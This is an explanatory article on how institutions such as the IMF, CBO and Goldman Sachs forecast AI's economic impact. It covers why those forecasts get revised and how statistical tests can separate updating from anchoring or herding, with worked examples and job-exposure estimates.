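# What large revisions in institutional AI impact forecasts reveal about their reliability

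## What institutions forecast about AI, and what counts as a revision

Institutional forecasts of AI's impact are published estimates of how artificial intelligence will affect work, productivity and economic growth. International organisations, central banks, budget offices, consultancies and investment banks produce them, and governments and companies use them for planning. Such forecasts multiplied after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and introduced generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) to a mass public. Many of the forecasters have changed their figures since then. Some changes reflect something the forecaster has learned about AI, while others come from counting different jobs, covering a different decade or allowing for a war. Readers have to distinguish between these cases to judge how far to trust the next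 figure.

### Who makes the forecasts, and for what

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its member countries' economies and lends to those in crisis, publishes a forecast of world growth several times a year and, separately, staff studies of AI. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) treats understanding AI as necessary for giving IMF members good policy advice. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, estimates how much AI could add to its members' productivity, also to inform policy. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, estimates which occupations AI could change. The World Economic Forum, the foundation behind the annual Davos meeting, surveys large employers about the jobs they expect to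 add and cut.

Goldman Sachs is an investment bank whose economists write for clients who trade shares and bonds. The consultancies McKinsey and PwC publish their forecasts for free and sell advice to companies, including advice on adopting AI. A large forecast is better advertising for that advice than a small one, though that doesn't make the forecasts wrong.

The US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of England care about AI mainly because it could speed up productivity growth, which lets an economy expand without pushing up prices and so affects their interest rate decisions. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) does research on their behalf. The Trump administration made an expected AI productivity boost central to its demands for lower interest rates, and Kevin Warsh, its nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, took up the argument, according to Kitco's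 *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026). The official estimate of that boost was 10 basis points, or a tenth of a percentage point (pp), a year.

That estimate came from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which supplies the US Congress with nonpartisan budget figures. CBO (2026) projects the economy and the budget ten years ahead, assuming that tax and spending laws stay broadly as they are. CBO (2026) wrote in January that it aims to land "in the middle of the range of likely outcomes". This is a sensible target for a budget office, because assuming too much growth makes future debt look smaller than it will be. An investment bank has no duty to aim for the middle, and its economists may well be describing what could happen if things go right.

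### Four quantities

The forecasters publish figures for four things, and much confusion comes from mixing them up.

One is exposure, economists' term for the share of tasks or jobs that AI could in principle perform or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. IMF staff put it at about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging and developing economies and 26% in low-income countries, and the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) repeats these figures. Estimates depend heavily on what one counts. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen forecasts with their assumptions. In that collection, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, calls a job exposed if AI could do at least half its tasks, and finds that 42% of jobs are exposed. The economist Daron Acemoglu counts tasks instead and gets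 20%. He then assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those tasks within ten years (the adoption rate), or 4.6% of all tasks.

Forecasters also publish estimates of jobs gained and lost. Goldman Sachs reported in 2023 that AI exposed 300 million full-time jobs worldwide, a figure easily misread as job losses. For the United States, it expected AI to replace 7% of employment, assist 63% and leave 30% unaffected. A forecast of employment needs an estimate of new jobs as well as losses.

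Institutions also forecast how much AI will add to productivity or to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. The amount added is the difference between a world with AI and an otherwise identical world without it. These forecasts are hard to check because nobody will observe the world without AI.

Finally, institutions forecast overall economic growth, but AI is one influence among many, so its effect cannot be worked out from the total alone. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) forecasts world economic growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.2% in 2027, and lists a reassessment of hopes for AI productivity among the risks. In January, CBO forecast that US growth would average 1.8% a year in 2027 and 2028, with generative AI raising it and low immigration lowering it.

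### Putting the figures in one unit

In March 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years and US labour productivity growth by nearly 1.5 percentage points a year. If sustained for ten years, the US gain would raise productivity by about 15%, more than twice the percentage increase forecast for world GDP.

A 7% gain over ten years works out to about 0.68% of extra growth a year, since 1.07^(1/10) − 1 = 0.0068. Extra growth of 1.5% a year for ten years would raise the level by 16%, since 1.015^10 = 1.16. The two forecasts also cover different regions, and the ten years in the US forecast begin only once businesses have widely adopted AI, which may be many years after 2023.

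Fortune (2026) reported CBO's estimate that AI would make US output 1% higher by 2036, while Kitco reported it as 10 basis points of extra growth a year. These are the same estimate, because 1.01^(1/10) − 1 is just under 0.001, or 10 basis points. The table does the same conversion for CBO's figure and several from Cunningham's collection.

| Forecast | Headline | What it measures | Extra growth a year |
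|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 7% over ten years | World GDP | 0.68% |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | nearly 1.5 pp a year | US labour productivity | 1.5% |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | at most 0.71% over ten years | US total factor productivity | 0.07% |
| BIS staff, 2024 | almost 30% after ten years | GDP | about 2.5% |
| IMF staff, 2025 | about 1% over five years | European productivity | 0.2% |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 1.5% by 2035 | US productivity and GDP | 0.15% |
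| CBO, 2026 | 1% by 2036 | US output | 0.1% |

Even the figures in the last column are not fully comparable, because some are for labour productivity and others for total factor productivity (TFP). Labour productivity is output per hour worked. TFP growth is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains. When TFP rises, new equipment becomes more profitable, so firms install more of it, which gives each worker more capital. If capital earns one-third of national income, labour productivity eventually rises by 1/(1 − 1/3), or 1.5, times the rise in TFP. The OECD's 2024 estimates for the United States are consistent with this, at 0.25 to 0.6 pp a year for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 pp for labour productivity.

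The World Bank reports Goldman Sachs's forecast as a gain of about 1 percentage point a year, but Goldman Sachs published 1.5. The difference comes from a conversion between two measures, not from a revision. Goldman Sachs forecast labour productivity, and the World Bank converts labour productivity figures to total factor productivity (TFP) by assuming a capital share of one-third, which leaves two-thirds of 1.5, or 1.

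A higher level of GDP is also different from a higher growth rate, although the two can look alike over a single decade and differ widely only over several. Penn Wharton's economists expect AI to leave US GDP 1.5% higher in 2035, just under 3% higher in 2055 and 3.7% higher in 2075. The gain grows slowly because AI's boost to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fades. In a 2023 essay for the Brookings Institution, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek described a much stronger effect, with a one-off gain of 18% over ten years plus a lasting extra point of growth because AI speeds up innovation. Under those assumptions, output nearly doubles in twenty years.

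Institutions also use the word "baseline" in different ways. It normally means an institution's central forecast, while a scenario holds only if its stated assumptions hold. The World Bank follows this usage. Its baseline has world productivity growing at 0.8% a year, and its AI scenarios, which it describes as illustrative upper bounds, add 0.6 pp, 1 pp or more. Barhoumi and colleagues, however, call one of their two scenarios the baseline, although both assume that AI can do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks by the early 2030s. They also write that there is no single baseline AI future. The IMF's economists called their April 2026 forecast a "reference forecast" instead of a baseline because of the war in the Middle East, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*.

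### Four reasons a published number changes

Strictly, a revision is the difference between an institution's newer and older forecasts of the same quantity for the same date. Each dated edition of a forecast is called a vintage. Many of the changes reported as revisions in the news don't meet this definition, and those that do can have several causes.

The most interesting cause of revisions is *new evidence* about AI, such as a trial showing how much faster people work with it or a count of the firms that use it. A change at the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) may be an example. In December 2024, CBO (2024) described the direction, size and timing of AI's effects on the federal budget as uncertain. By its 2026 outlook, it was adding 0.1 percentage points a year to its forecast of total factor productivity growth because of AI, according to the think tank Third Way. Some of that change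 may reflect new evidence, and some may reflect only a decision to include AI in the forecast.

A new method can change a forecast even when the facts haven't changed. Acemoglu's paper estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by 0.71% over ten years, but the estimate falls to 0.53% after allowing for tasks that are harder for AI to learn than those in the early trials.

*A new scope or horizon* changes the question. IMF staff applied Acemoglu's method to Europe but looked five years ahead instead of ten. Their 1% estimate implies a yearly gain almost three times as large as Acemoglu's 0.71% does. Third Way's comparison of CBO's outlooks has a similar weakness. It compares average growth of 1.8% in the 2026 outlook with 1.6% in the previous report, and credits AI with a key part of the rise. When CBO compared its 2026 outlook with the January 2025 one for the same years, it found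 faster growth in 2026 and generally the same growth afterwards.

*A new starting point* means that the economy, the law or the world has changed since the last forecast. CBO traced the changes between its September 2025 and January 2026 forecasts to a government shutdown, tariffs and immigration. The IMF's forecast for world growth in 2026 slipped to 3.0% in July, and Nukta's *Middle East war offsets AI gains as IMF sees slower global growth* describes a war offsetting part of a boost from AI. A revision of a tenth of a point can therefore be the net result of two larger ones in opposite directions. CBO sorts the changes in its deficit projections into legislative, economic and technical ones, as the American Action Forum, a think tank, notes, but none of these categories isolates AI.

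A revision counts as an update about AI only if it comes from new evidence. The other causes are often good reasons to publish a different number, but readers learn nothing new about the technology from them.

### What there was to learn

The most useful dated record of evidence about model abilities since ChatGPT comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks, have a model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve of the model's success rate against human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

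OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of four minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Two years later the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by the start of 2026 and about twelve for its successor, Opus 4.6. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) put the best public models at up to 27 hours.

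METR's measure changed along the way. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, and METR (2026) stressed how much depends on defining which tasks to measure. According to the log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it corrected a statistical mistake in March and warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The 27-hour figure rests on newer, harder tasks. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

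A forecaster should react only to the part of the news that was not already expected. Kwa and colleagues had measured a doubling time of about seven months in data going back to 2019. At that pace, one hour in March 2025 would become roughly seven hours by November 2026. The actual figure was 27 hours, so the surprise was about fourfold, which is large but much smaller than the full 27-fold rise. This judgement is tricky even for a specialist. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed 24 hours for the end of the year, and by March thought that guess much too low. November's figure was just above it, though the harder tasks make the comparison rough.

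A longer horizon also does not translate directly into GDP. METR's tasks are self-contained, mostly software, and easy to mark, and METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's working day. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested six models, including the two strongest, on real tasks from the group's own work. None met the group's standard for employees. Use has also spread more slowly than ability has grown. The World Bank reported in June 2026 that fewer than one in five US firms were using AI. The record therefore gives forecasters of exposure the clearest reason to revise, because forecasters of productivity also have to consider how many firms use the new abilities.

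Updating, anchoring or herding could explain how the institutions responded to this news. An institution that updated changed its forecast by as much as the new evidence warranted. One that anchored stayed too close to its earlier figure, so its revisions came late and in small steps in one direction. One that herded moved towards others' forecasts further than its own evidence supported. Agreement alone does not establish herding, because forecasters often take their data or parameters from the same few studies, which can make their forecasts similar even when nobody copies anyone's conclusion. The BIS economists who assumed a gain of 1.5 pp a year drew it from Goldman Sachs and the Brookings essay, and the IMF's estimate for Europe uses Acemoglu's 23% adoption rate.

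## How to tell updating from anchoring and herding

An institution that raises its AI forecast may be updating, anchoring or herding, and the new figure alone does not show which. Economists have faced the same problem for decades with forecasts of growth and inflation, and they have built statistical tests for it. Most of the tests rely on the principle that a rational forecast's errors should not be predictable from information available when it was made.

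### Why revisions should be unpredictable

A rational forecast is the average of the outcomes that the forecaster thinks possible, each weighted by its probability. It already contains whatever the forecaster knows, including any expectation about next year's edition:

expected next forecast = current forecast

Suppose an economist publishes a forecast of 0.5% for AI's effect on GDP while expecting to publish 0.8% a year later. That economist already believes 0.8% and should have published it. Only new information justifies a revision, and nobody can know in advance whether it will raise or lower the forecast. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.

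If each revision reflects only news, it should have no correlation with the revision before it. In the equation

revision now = b × previous revision + error

b should then be zero. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested this idea on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Fifty of the 51 tests showed a positive correlation, so upward revisions tended to follow upward ones and cuts tended to follow cuts. The method requires only the forecasts and not the outcomes, which is a great advantage with AI.

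### What anchoring looks like

Anchoring produces this pattern. Suppose the evidence supports a forecast of 2.0% year after year. An institution starts at 0.5%, and each year it moves its forecast a quarter of the remaining way to 2.0%.

| Year | Forecast (%) | Revision (pp) | Remaining error (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | – | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | +0.38 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.16 | +0.28 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1.37 | +0.21 | 0.63 |
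| 4 | 1.53 | +0.16 | 0.47 |

Every revision is upward, and each is three-quarters of the one before, so a reader could predict where the forecast was heading without knowing anything about AI. After revisions of 0.28 and 0.21 percentage points, the remaining revisions add up to 0.21 × 0.75/(1 − 0.75) = 0.63 points, which would raise the forecast from 1.37% to 2.0%. The institution could have made this calculation in year 3 and published 2.0% at once.

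Still, a run of upward revisions doesn't prove anchoring. If an unbiased forecaster's revisions are equally likely to go up or down, three in a row will go the same way a quarter of the time. Steady drift can even be the rational response to the absence of bad news. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of a politician who will win unless she makes a gaffe before election day. With three weeks to go and an even chance of a gaffe each week, her probability of winning is one-eighth. It rises to a quarter after one week without a gaffe, to a half after two and to certainty after three. Each upward revision is correct, because a gaffe would have cut the probability to zero.

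Similarly, an economist who thinks AI progress may stall can justifiably raise their forecast a little after each year without a stall. On average, the rare large cuts when a stall does happen balance these small rises, but anyone watching a single technology may see only the rises. Repeated rises are therefore stronger evidence of anchoring when the institution named no risk that had failed to materialise.

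### How far a forecast may move

A large revision can be a correct update. A forecaster who gives equal odds to AI adding 3% to GDP or nothing should publish 1.5%, then move to 3% or zero once the evidence settles the question. We can interpret the size of a revision only by comparing it with the uncertainty the forecaster claimed.

Augenblick and Rabin's test makes this comparison. For an event that either happens or doesn't, they measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecaster's probability. This is greatest at 50% and zero at certainty. They measure movement by squaring each change in p and adding up the squares. For a rational forecaster

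expected sum of squared changes in p = expected fall in p(1 − p)

The probability p that two coin tosses both come up heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, p falls to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, p rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100%, so the movement is 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, as the equation requires. A forecaster whose movement is on average more than the initial uncertainty is over-reacting to news or forgetting earlier evidence, while one whose movement is less is under-reacting or staying too close to the starting point.

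Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. Prices in a large sports betting market moved by about the right amount.

For a quantity such as GDP growth, the variance of the forecaster's beliefs replaces p(1 − p), and the squared revisions should on average add up to the fall in variance. Suppose an institution forecasts 0.5% with a 90% range from 0.2% to 0.8%, and its beliefs follow a bell curve. The standard deviation is then about 0.18, and the variance about 0.033. A revision to 1.0% has a square of 0.25, more than seven times what the institution should have expected from all its future revisions combined. A revision that large should occur at most 13% of the time for any beliefs with that variance, and less than 1% of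 the time if revisions also follow a bell curve. The most likely explanation is that the original range was too narrow, though the new figure may still be a good response to the evidence.

The test cannot work without a range. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of single-number forecasts, however wild, is almost certain to occur under some set of possible beliefs. A forecast that swings between 0.5% and 3% every year could be rational for someone who thought effects of −50% and +50% were possible. A set of scenarios does not replace the range, because scenarios usually come without probabilities.

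### Comparing revisions with outcomes

Once the outcome is known, a more direct test becomes possible. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, proposed the one that most later work uses. They take the average forecast of a group and regress its eventual error on its latest revision:

outcome − forecast = c + β × (forecast − previous forecast) + error

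All three terms refer to the same quantity on the same date. If β is zero, the revision does not help to predict the error. A positive β means forecasts that had just gone up were still too low, so forecasters under-reacted. A negative β means they over-reacted. In the table above, the remaining error is always three times the latest revision, so β is 3.

The slope also measures the degree of under-reaction. Forecasters put a weight of β/(1 + β) on their previous forecast, which is 3/4 in the example. Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated β at 1.23 for US inflation forecasts between 1969 and 2010, which implies a weight of about 0.55 on the previous forecast and 0.45 on the news. Pooled forecasts of other variables in twelve industrialised countries gave an almost identical slope.

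But a positive slope has several possible causes. Some forecasters may look at new data only occasionally, and on this reading the inflation estimate implies a fresh look every six or seven months. Others may look constantly but receive noisy information, which they rightly discount. Or they may know the right figure and move towards it slowly because their clients dislike sudden changes of story. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that a forecaster who minimises

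(outcome − forecast)² + α × (forecast − previous forecast)²

generates the same regression, with a slope of α. They doubt that reputation is the main cause, because consumers' expectations also show under-reaction and consumers have no clients. That argument may be weaker for an institution such as the IMF, whose readers compare each edition with the last.

Under-reaction also varies with circumstances. It shrank after a few quarters of recession, and Coibion and Gorodnichenko found little of it in forecasts made shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which every forecaster saw at once. ChatGPT's release was also highly visible, but its consequences for GDP were far less clear, so economists may not have adjusted their forecasts as quickly.

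A group's average forecast can also behave differently from its members' forecasts. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) ran the same regression on average and individual forecasts, using 22 series from two surveys of US professional forecasters. The slope for the averages was positive in 17 series, which indicates under-reaction. The slope for individuals was negative in 14 series, which indicates over-reaction, and most of those 14 slopes were statistically significant.

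Individual forecasters can over-react to news while their average forecast under-reacts. Suppose the right forecast has risen by 1.0, and each forecaster sees a noisy signal of the rise that deserves a weight of 0.25. Each gives it 50% too much weight, or 0.375, which is roughly the degree of over-reaction that Bordalo and colleagues estimate. A forecaster with an unusually high signal therefore raises their forecast too far. Across the group the noise cancels out, so the average signal is 1.0, but the average forecast rises by only 0.375 because no forecaster has taken account of what the others saw.

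An institution's AI forecast is more like an individual's than a survey average, so it may not share the under-reaction found in averages. The finding about individuals is disputed. Fuhrer, in a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, examined individual responses in American and European surveys and found that people significantly under-react to news and seem to anchor on a long-run average or some other salient figure. For real GDP, the variable closest to AI growth forecasts, Bordalo and colleagues' individual slopes are small and have opposite signs, −0.15 in one survey and 0.11 in the other.

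Some of the disagreement may come from the kind of news involved. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If economists do the same, they probably make too much of a single impressive product launch and too little of several years of steady gains on METR's tasks.

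Campbell and Sharpe (2007), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, tested for anchoring more directly. They treat a published forecast as a mixture:

forecast = λ × unbiased forecast + (1 − λ) × anchor

If λ is below 1, forecasts stay too close to the anchor. Nobody outside can observe the unbiased forecast, but the mixture implies something that anyone can check, namely that the error depends on the distance between forecast and anchor:

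outcome − forecast = γ × (forecast − anchor) + error, where γ = (1 − λ)/λ

The anchor in their study was the latest published value of the series, or its average over three months. They examined ten monthly US series, including retail sales and consumer confidence, from the 1990s to 2006. The slope γ was positive for all ten when the anchor was the previous month's value. For consumer confidence γ was 0.71, so forecasters put about 40% of the weight on that value (0.71/1.71). For retail sales the weight was about 20%, and the distance from the anchor explained a quarter of the variation in the errors.

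The natural anchor for an AI forecaster is the previous edition of its own forecast. With this anchor, Campbell and Sharpe's equation becomes Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression, and γ is the same as β. In the worked example, λ = 0.25, so γ = 3.

Campbell and Sharpe do not call the forecasters irrational, since staying near a familiar figure may help their careers. They also found that bond traders allowed for the bias. Interest rates responded to the unpredictable part of each error and hardly at all to the part that anchoring had made predictable. Readers of AI forecasts could in principle make the same allowance, but they don't have years of monthly errors to learn from, as the bond traders did.

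### Agreement without copying

Herding is harder to establish, because shared inputs can also make forecasts move together. Suppose two institutions have different estimates of how many tasks AI can do but take the time saved per task from the same trial. If a better trial halves the estimated saving, both forecasts halve within months of each other. An outside observer could mistake this for one institution following the other. Models that turn task estimates into economic growth share several such parameters.

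Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, developed a test that allows for shared information. It compares each forecast with the consensus (the average forecast at the time) and with the outcome:

S = ½ × [P(forecast > outcome, given forecast > consensus) + P(forecast < outcome, given forecast < consensus)]

An unbiased forecaster is too high as often as too low, whichever side of the consensus the forecast is on, so S is ½. A herding forecaster whose evidence points above the consensus publishes a lower forecast, closer to the consensus. The outcome then tends to be above the forecast, and S falls below ½. If forecasters exaggerate their differences from the consensus, S rises above ½.

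Averaging the two probabilities cancels errors that all forecasters share. If they all rely on a trial that understated the time AI saves, and all their forecasts turn out too low, the first probability drops to zero and the second rises to one, which leaves S at ½. Copying would move S away from ½, because forecasters would be publishing figures closer to the consensus than their evidence supported.

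Bernhardt and colleagues built the test for analysts who forecast company earnings, and found that they overshoot the consensus in the direction of their own information, which is the opposite of herding. Macroeconomic forecasters seem to behave in much the same way. Clements (2015), in *Do US macroeconomic forecasters exaggerate their differences?*, applied the test to US growth and inflation forecasts and found this overshooting at every horizon except the shortest, where forecasters tended to herd.

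Other popular tests can detect herding where there is none. Clements (2018), in *Do Macroforecasters Herd?*, shows that forecasters can appear to herd if the differences between them are mostly noise, or if some absorb information more slowly. A forecaster who is above the average by accident will probably be closer to it next time, and a test that looks for movement towards the average will count this as copying. He finds no support for herding in US growth and inflation forecasts from 1981 to 2013. So the usual evidence gives no strong reason to assume that institutions copy each other on AI, though forecasters have much less evidence of their own to rely on when they make long-range forecasts of a new technology.

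If an institution publishes its inputs and formula, a reader can redo the calculation to help distinguish shared inputs from copying. When the published figure follows from the inputs, and the inputs come from a study that other forecasters also used, the shared study is enough to explain the agreement. Herding becomes more plausible when the institution has added a judgmental adjustment that brings its figure closer to the others. The timing of revisions also helps, because forecasts that rely on the same study should move after that study changes, while an institution that herds should move after others publish, even without new evidence.

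Using the same inputs is not herding, but it still makes a group of forecasts less informative than the same number of independent ones. If the errors of five equally accurate forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, their average is only about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasts, since 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8) = 1.19.

### How the IMF and private forecasters have done

The tests find biases in ordinary forecasts, but those for growth are modest. In Bordalo and colleagues' data, the slope for average forecasts of US real GDP is 0.44 in one survey and 0.57 in the other, against 1.41 for one measure of inflation. A group that raises its growth forecast by one percentage point should therefore expect actual growth to be about half a point above the new figure. Neither growth slope is significant at the 5% level. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite an estimate that correcting for under-reaction would have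 cut the average squared error of consensus forecasts by only about 5% between 2007 and 2009.

The reliability of IMF growth forecasts depends most on how far ahead they look. *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts, 2004–17* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found little bias in the short-term forecasts, which were about as accurate as the private forecasts collected by the company Consensus Economics. Forecasts for two to five years ahead tended to be too high, and in up to half of countries they were less accurate than assuming that growth would match its recent average.

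These two results imply that the IMF on average cuts its forecasts for a given year as that year approaches, because the forecasts start too high and end up about right. Readers at the time could have predicted the cuts, which violates Nordhaus's condition. The IMF's bias is towards optimism, whereas the institution in the worked example starts with a figure that is too low and gradually raises it.

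Most institutional forecasts of AI's effect cover five or ten years, so the IMF's good short-term record is weak evidence of their reliability. Its record at two to five years is more relevant, but the IMF made those forecasts with decades of growth data for each country, whereas forecasters of generative AI's effect began with almost no economic data.

### Why the tests fit AI only loosely

Each test needs data that AI forecasts mostly don't yet supply.

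| Test | Data it needs | Obstacle with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | a run of revisions to one forecast | few vintages, often with changed methods |
| Augenblick and Rabin | a range or probability in each vintage | scenarios without probabilities |
| Coibion and Gorodnichenko | revisions and outcomes over many periods | almost no outcomes yet |
| Campbell and Sharpe | outcomes and a known anchor | almost no outcomes yet |
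| Bernhardt and colleagues | outcomes and many forecasts of the same quantity | few outcomes, and institutions forecast different quantities |

Coibion and Gorodnichenko had more than forty years of quarterly surveys, but an institution that began forecasting generative AI's effects in 2023 and published once a year would have only four vintages, and so three revisions, by the end of 2026. Three revisions would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time, so such a run is weak evidence. It would take six in a row to bring that probability below 5%, since 2 × (1/2)⁶ is about 3%. Adding more institutions helps less than it seems to, because they all responded to the same few surprises about AI.

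Economists cannot check a ten-year forecast from 2023 until 2033, and even then they will have to estimate how much growth came from AI. They can check one- or two-year forecasts of adoption or employment much sooner and more easily. For a full record of revisions and outcomes, they have to look at earlier technologies, such as computers during the boom of the 1990s.

Changes of definition are a subtler problem because they can look like over-reaction. Suppose an institution raises its forecast by 0.3 points only because it has widened its definition of AI, while the outcome data still use the old definition. The revision is 0.3 higher and the eventual error 0.3 lower, which pushes the regression slope in the negative direction, as over-reaction would, although the institution has not reacted to any news. Bordalo and colleagues guard against a milder version of this problem, errors in recording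 the forecasts, by comparing revisions at one horizon with errors at another. That remedy would fail here because a change of definition affects the forecasts at every horizon.

Three rougher checks remain. The first is to remove the changes that come from scope, method or horizon and see whether the remaining revisions keep going in the same direction. The second is to see whether a new figure lies inside the range that the institution gave before. The third is to compare the size of a revision with the size of the surprise. A small revision between 2025 and 2026 could be correct updating for an institution that had already assumed rapid progress in AI, and anchoring for one that had not.

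## Estimates of how much work AI can do

Estimates of how much work AI can do go back further than other AI impact forecasts, and forecasters had the clearest reason to revise them when language models improved. Two Oxford researchers published the best-known early figure in 2013, and the OECD, McKinsey, the ILO and the IMF have since published their own. The headline shares range from 9% of jobs to 70% of working time. Some estimates have changed by far more than the technology did, usually because forecasters changed how they added up the tasks.

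### From tasks to a total

Most of these estimates rely on O*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor created in 1998 and updates with surveys of workers and experts. It covers almost 1,000 occupations, listing the tasks people do in each and scoring many skills and abilities by how important they are to the job and what level of each the job requires. For manual dexterity, for example, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level and open-heart surgery a high one. Economists also apply O*NET to other countries. Green (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, a chapter of the OECD's yearly employment report, defends this practice by citing a study that found an average correlation of 0.8 between O*NET's scores and similar ones from European, British and Canadian surveys.

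Next, someone rates how well AI could do each task or supply each ability. Felten, Raj and Seamans, whose exposure index Green uses, asked 200 online gig workers about each AI application, for instance whether image recognition could help with abilities such as near vision. They combined the answers with scores for how fast each application had improved. Researchers affiliated with OpenAI instead asked whether ChatGPT or a similar tool could at least halve the time a task takes.

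Finally, the economist adds up the ratings, weighting them by hours, wages or jobs. For example, an imaginary economy might have 100 people who all work the same hours.

| Occupation | Workers | Hourly wage | Working time AI could take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 20 | $20 | 80% |
| Accountants | 20 | $40 | 55% |
| Teachers | 10 | $30 | 40% |
| Shop assistants | 30 | $15 | 30% |
| Cleaners | 20 | $15 | 0% |

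AI could take over 40% of all hours, since 20 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.55 + 10 × 0.4 + 30 × 0.3 = 40. Weighted by pay, the share is 45%, mainly because accountants earn more than shop assistants. To count exposed jobs, the economist also needs a cut-off, such as half of a job's tasks, which Penn Wharton uses. Now suppose a better model raises the share of work AI can do by ten percentage points in every row of the table.

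| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hours | 40% | 50% |
| Share of wages | 45% | 55% |
| Jobs at least 10% exposed | 80% | 100% |
| Jobs at least 50% exposed | 40% | 50% |
| Jobs at least 70% exposed | 20% | 20% |
| Jobs in the most exposed fifth of occupations | 20% | 20% |

The same ratings give anything from 20% to 80% before the new model, and two of the six totals don't change with the improvement. The 70% total would jump to 40% if accountants gained another five points. The total in the last row depends only on the order of the occupations and how many people work in them, so it would stay at 20% however good AI became. The institutions use both kinds of rule in their figures.

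### Four figures for jobs at high risk

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, rated whole occupations. With machine learning researchers, they read O*NET's job descriptions and picked the 70 occupations they were most confident about. They gave an occupation a 1 if computers could do all its tasks and a 0 otherwise.

Frey and Osborne had labelled 70 occupations by whether they could be automated, and still needed ratings for the other 632. They chose nine O*NET scores for abilities they thought would be hardest to automate, including finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. They then trained a statistical model on how these scores relate to the 70 labels, and used it to give each of the 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. When they trained the model on half the labels and tested it on the rest, it scored 0.89 on a measure where 1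 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. This shows that their judgements followed a consistent pattern, but not that the judgements were correct.

Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations with a probability of automation above 70%, 19% were in medium-risk occupations and 33% were in low-risk ones. They wrote that the high-risk jobs could be automated "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and did not forecast how many jobs would disappear.

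Three years later, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016), commissioned by the OECD, applied Frey and Osborne's probabilities and 70% cut-off to individual workers. It used data from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which asks people what they do at work. The paper estimated how the probability varied with American workers' reported tasks, education and other characteristics, then used the resulting equation to predict a probability for each worker. This method reduced the estimated share of American workers at high risk from 47% to 9%. The average for 21 OECD countries was also 9%, with a range from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

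The whole 38-point fall came from the change in method, because Arntz and colleagues did not re-rate what computers could do. They justify the change by arguing that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but only 24% of these clerks work with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. They gave shop salespeople a 92% chance, but only 4% of them work with neither.

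But 9% is not clearly the better estimate. The survey recorded occupations only in broad groups, so Arntz and colleagues had to infer which of Frey and Osborne's detailed probabilities belonged to each worker. An equation fitted to such data tends to predict middling values, which can leave too few jobs above the 70% cut-off. Talking to customers also does little to protect a shop assistant's job if the customers start buying online.

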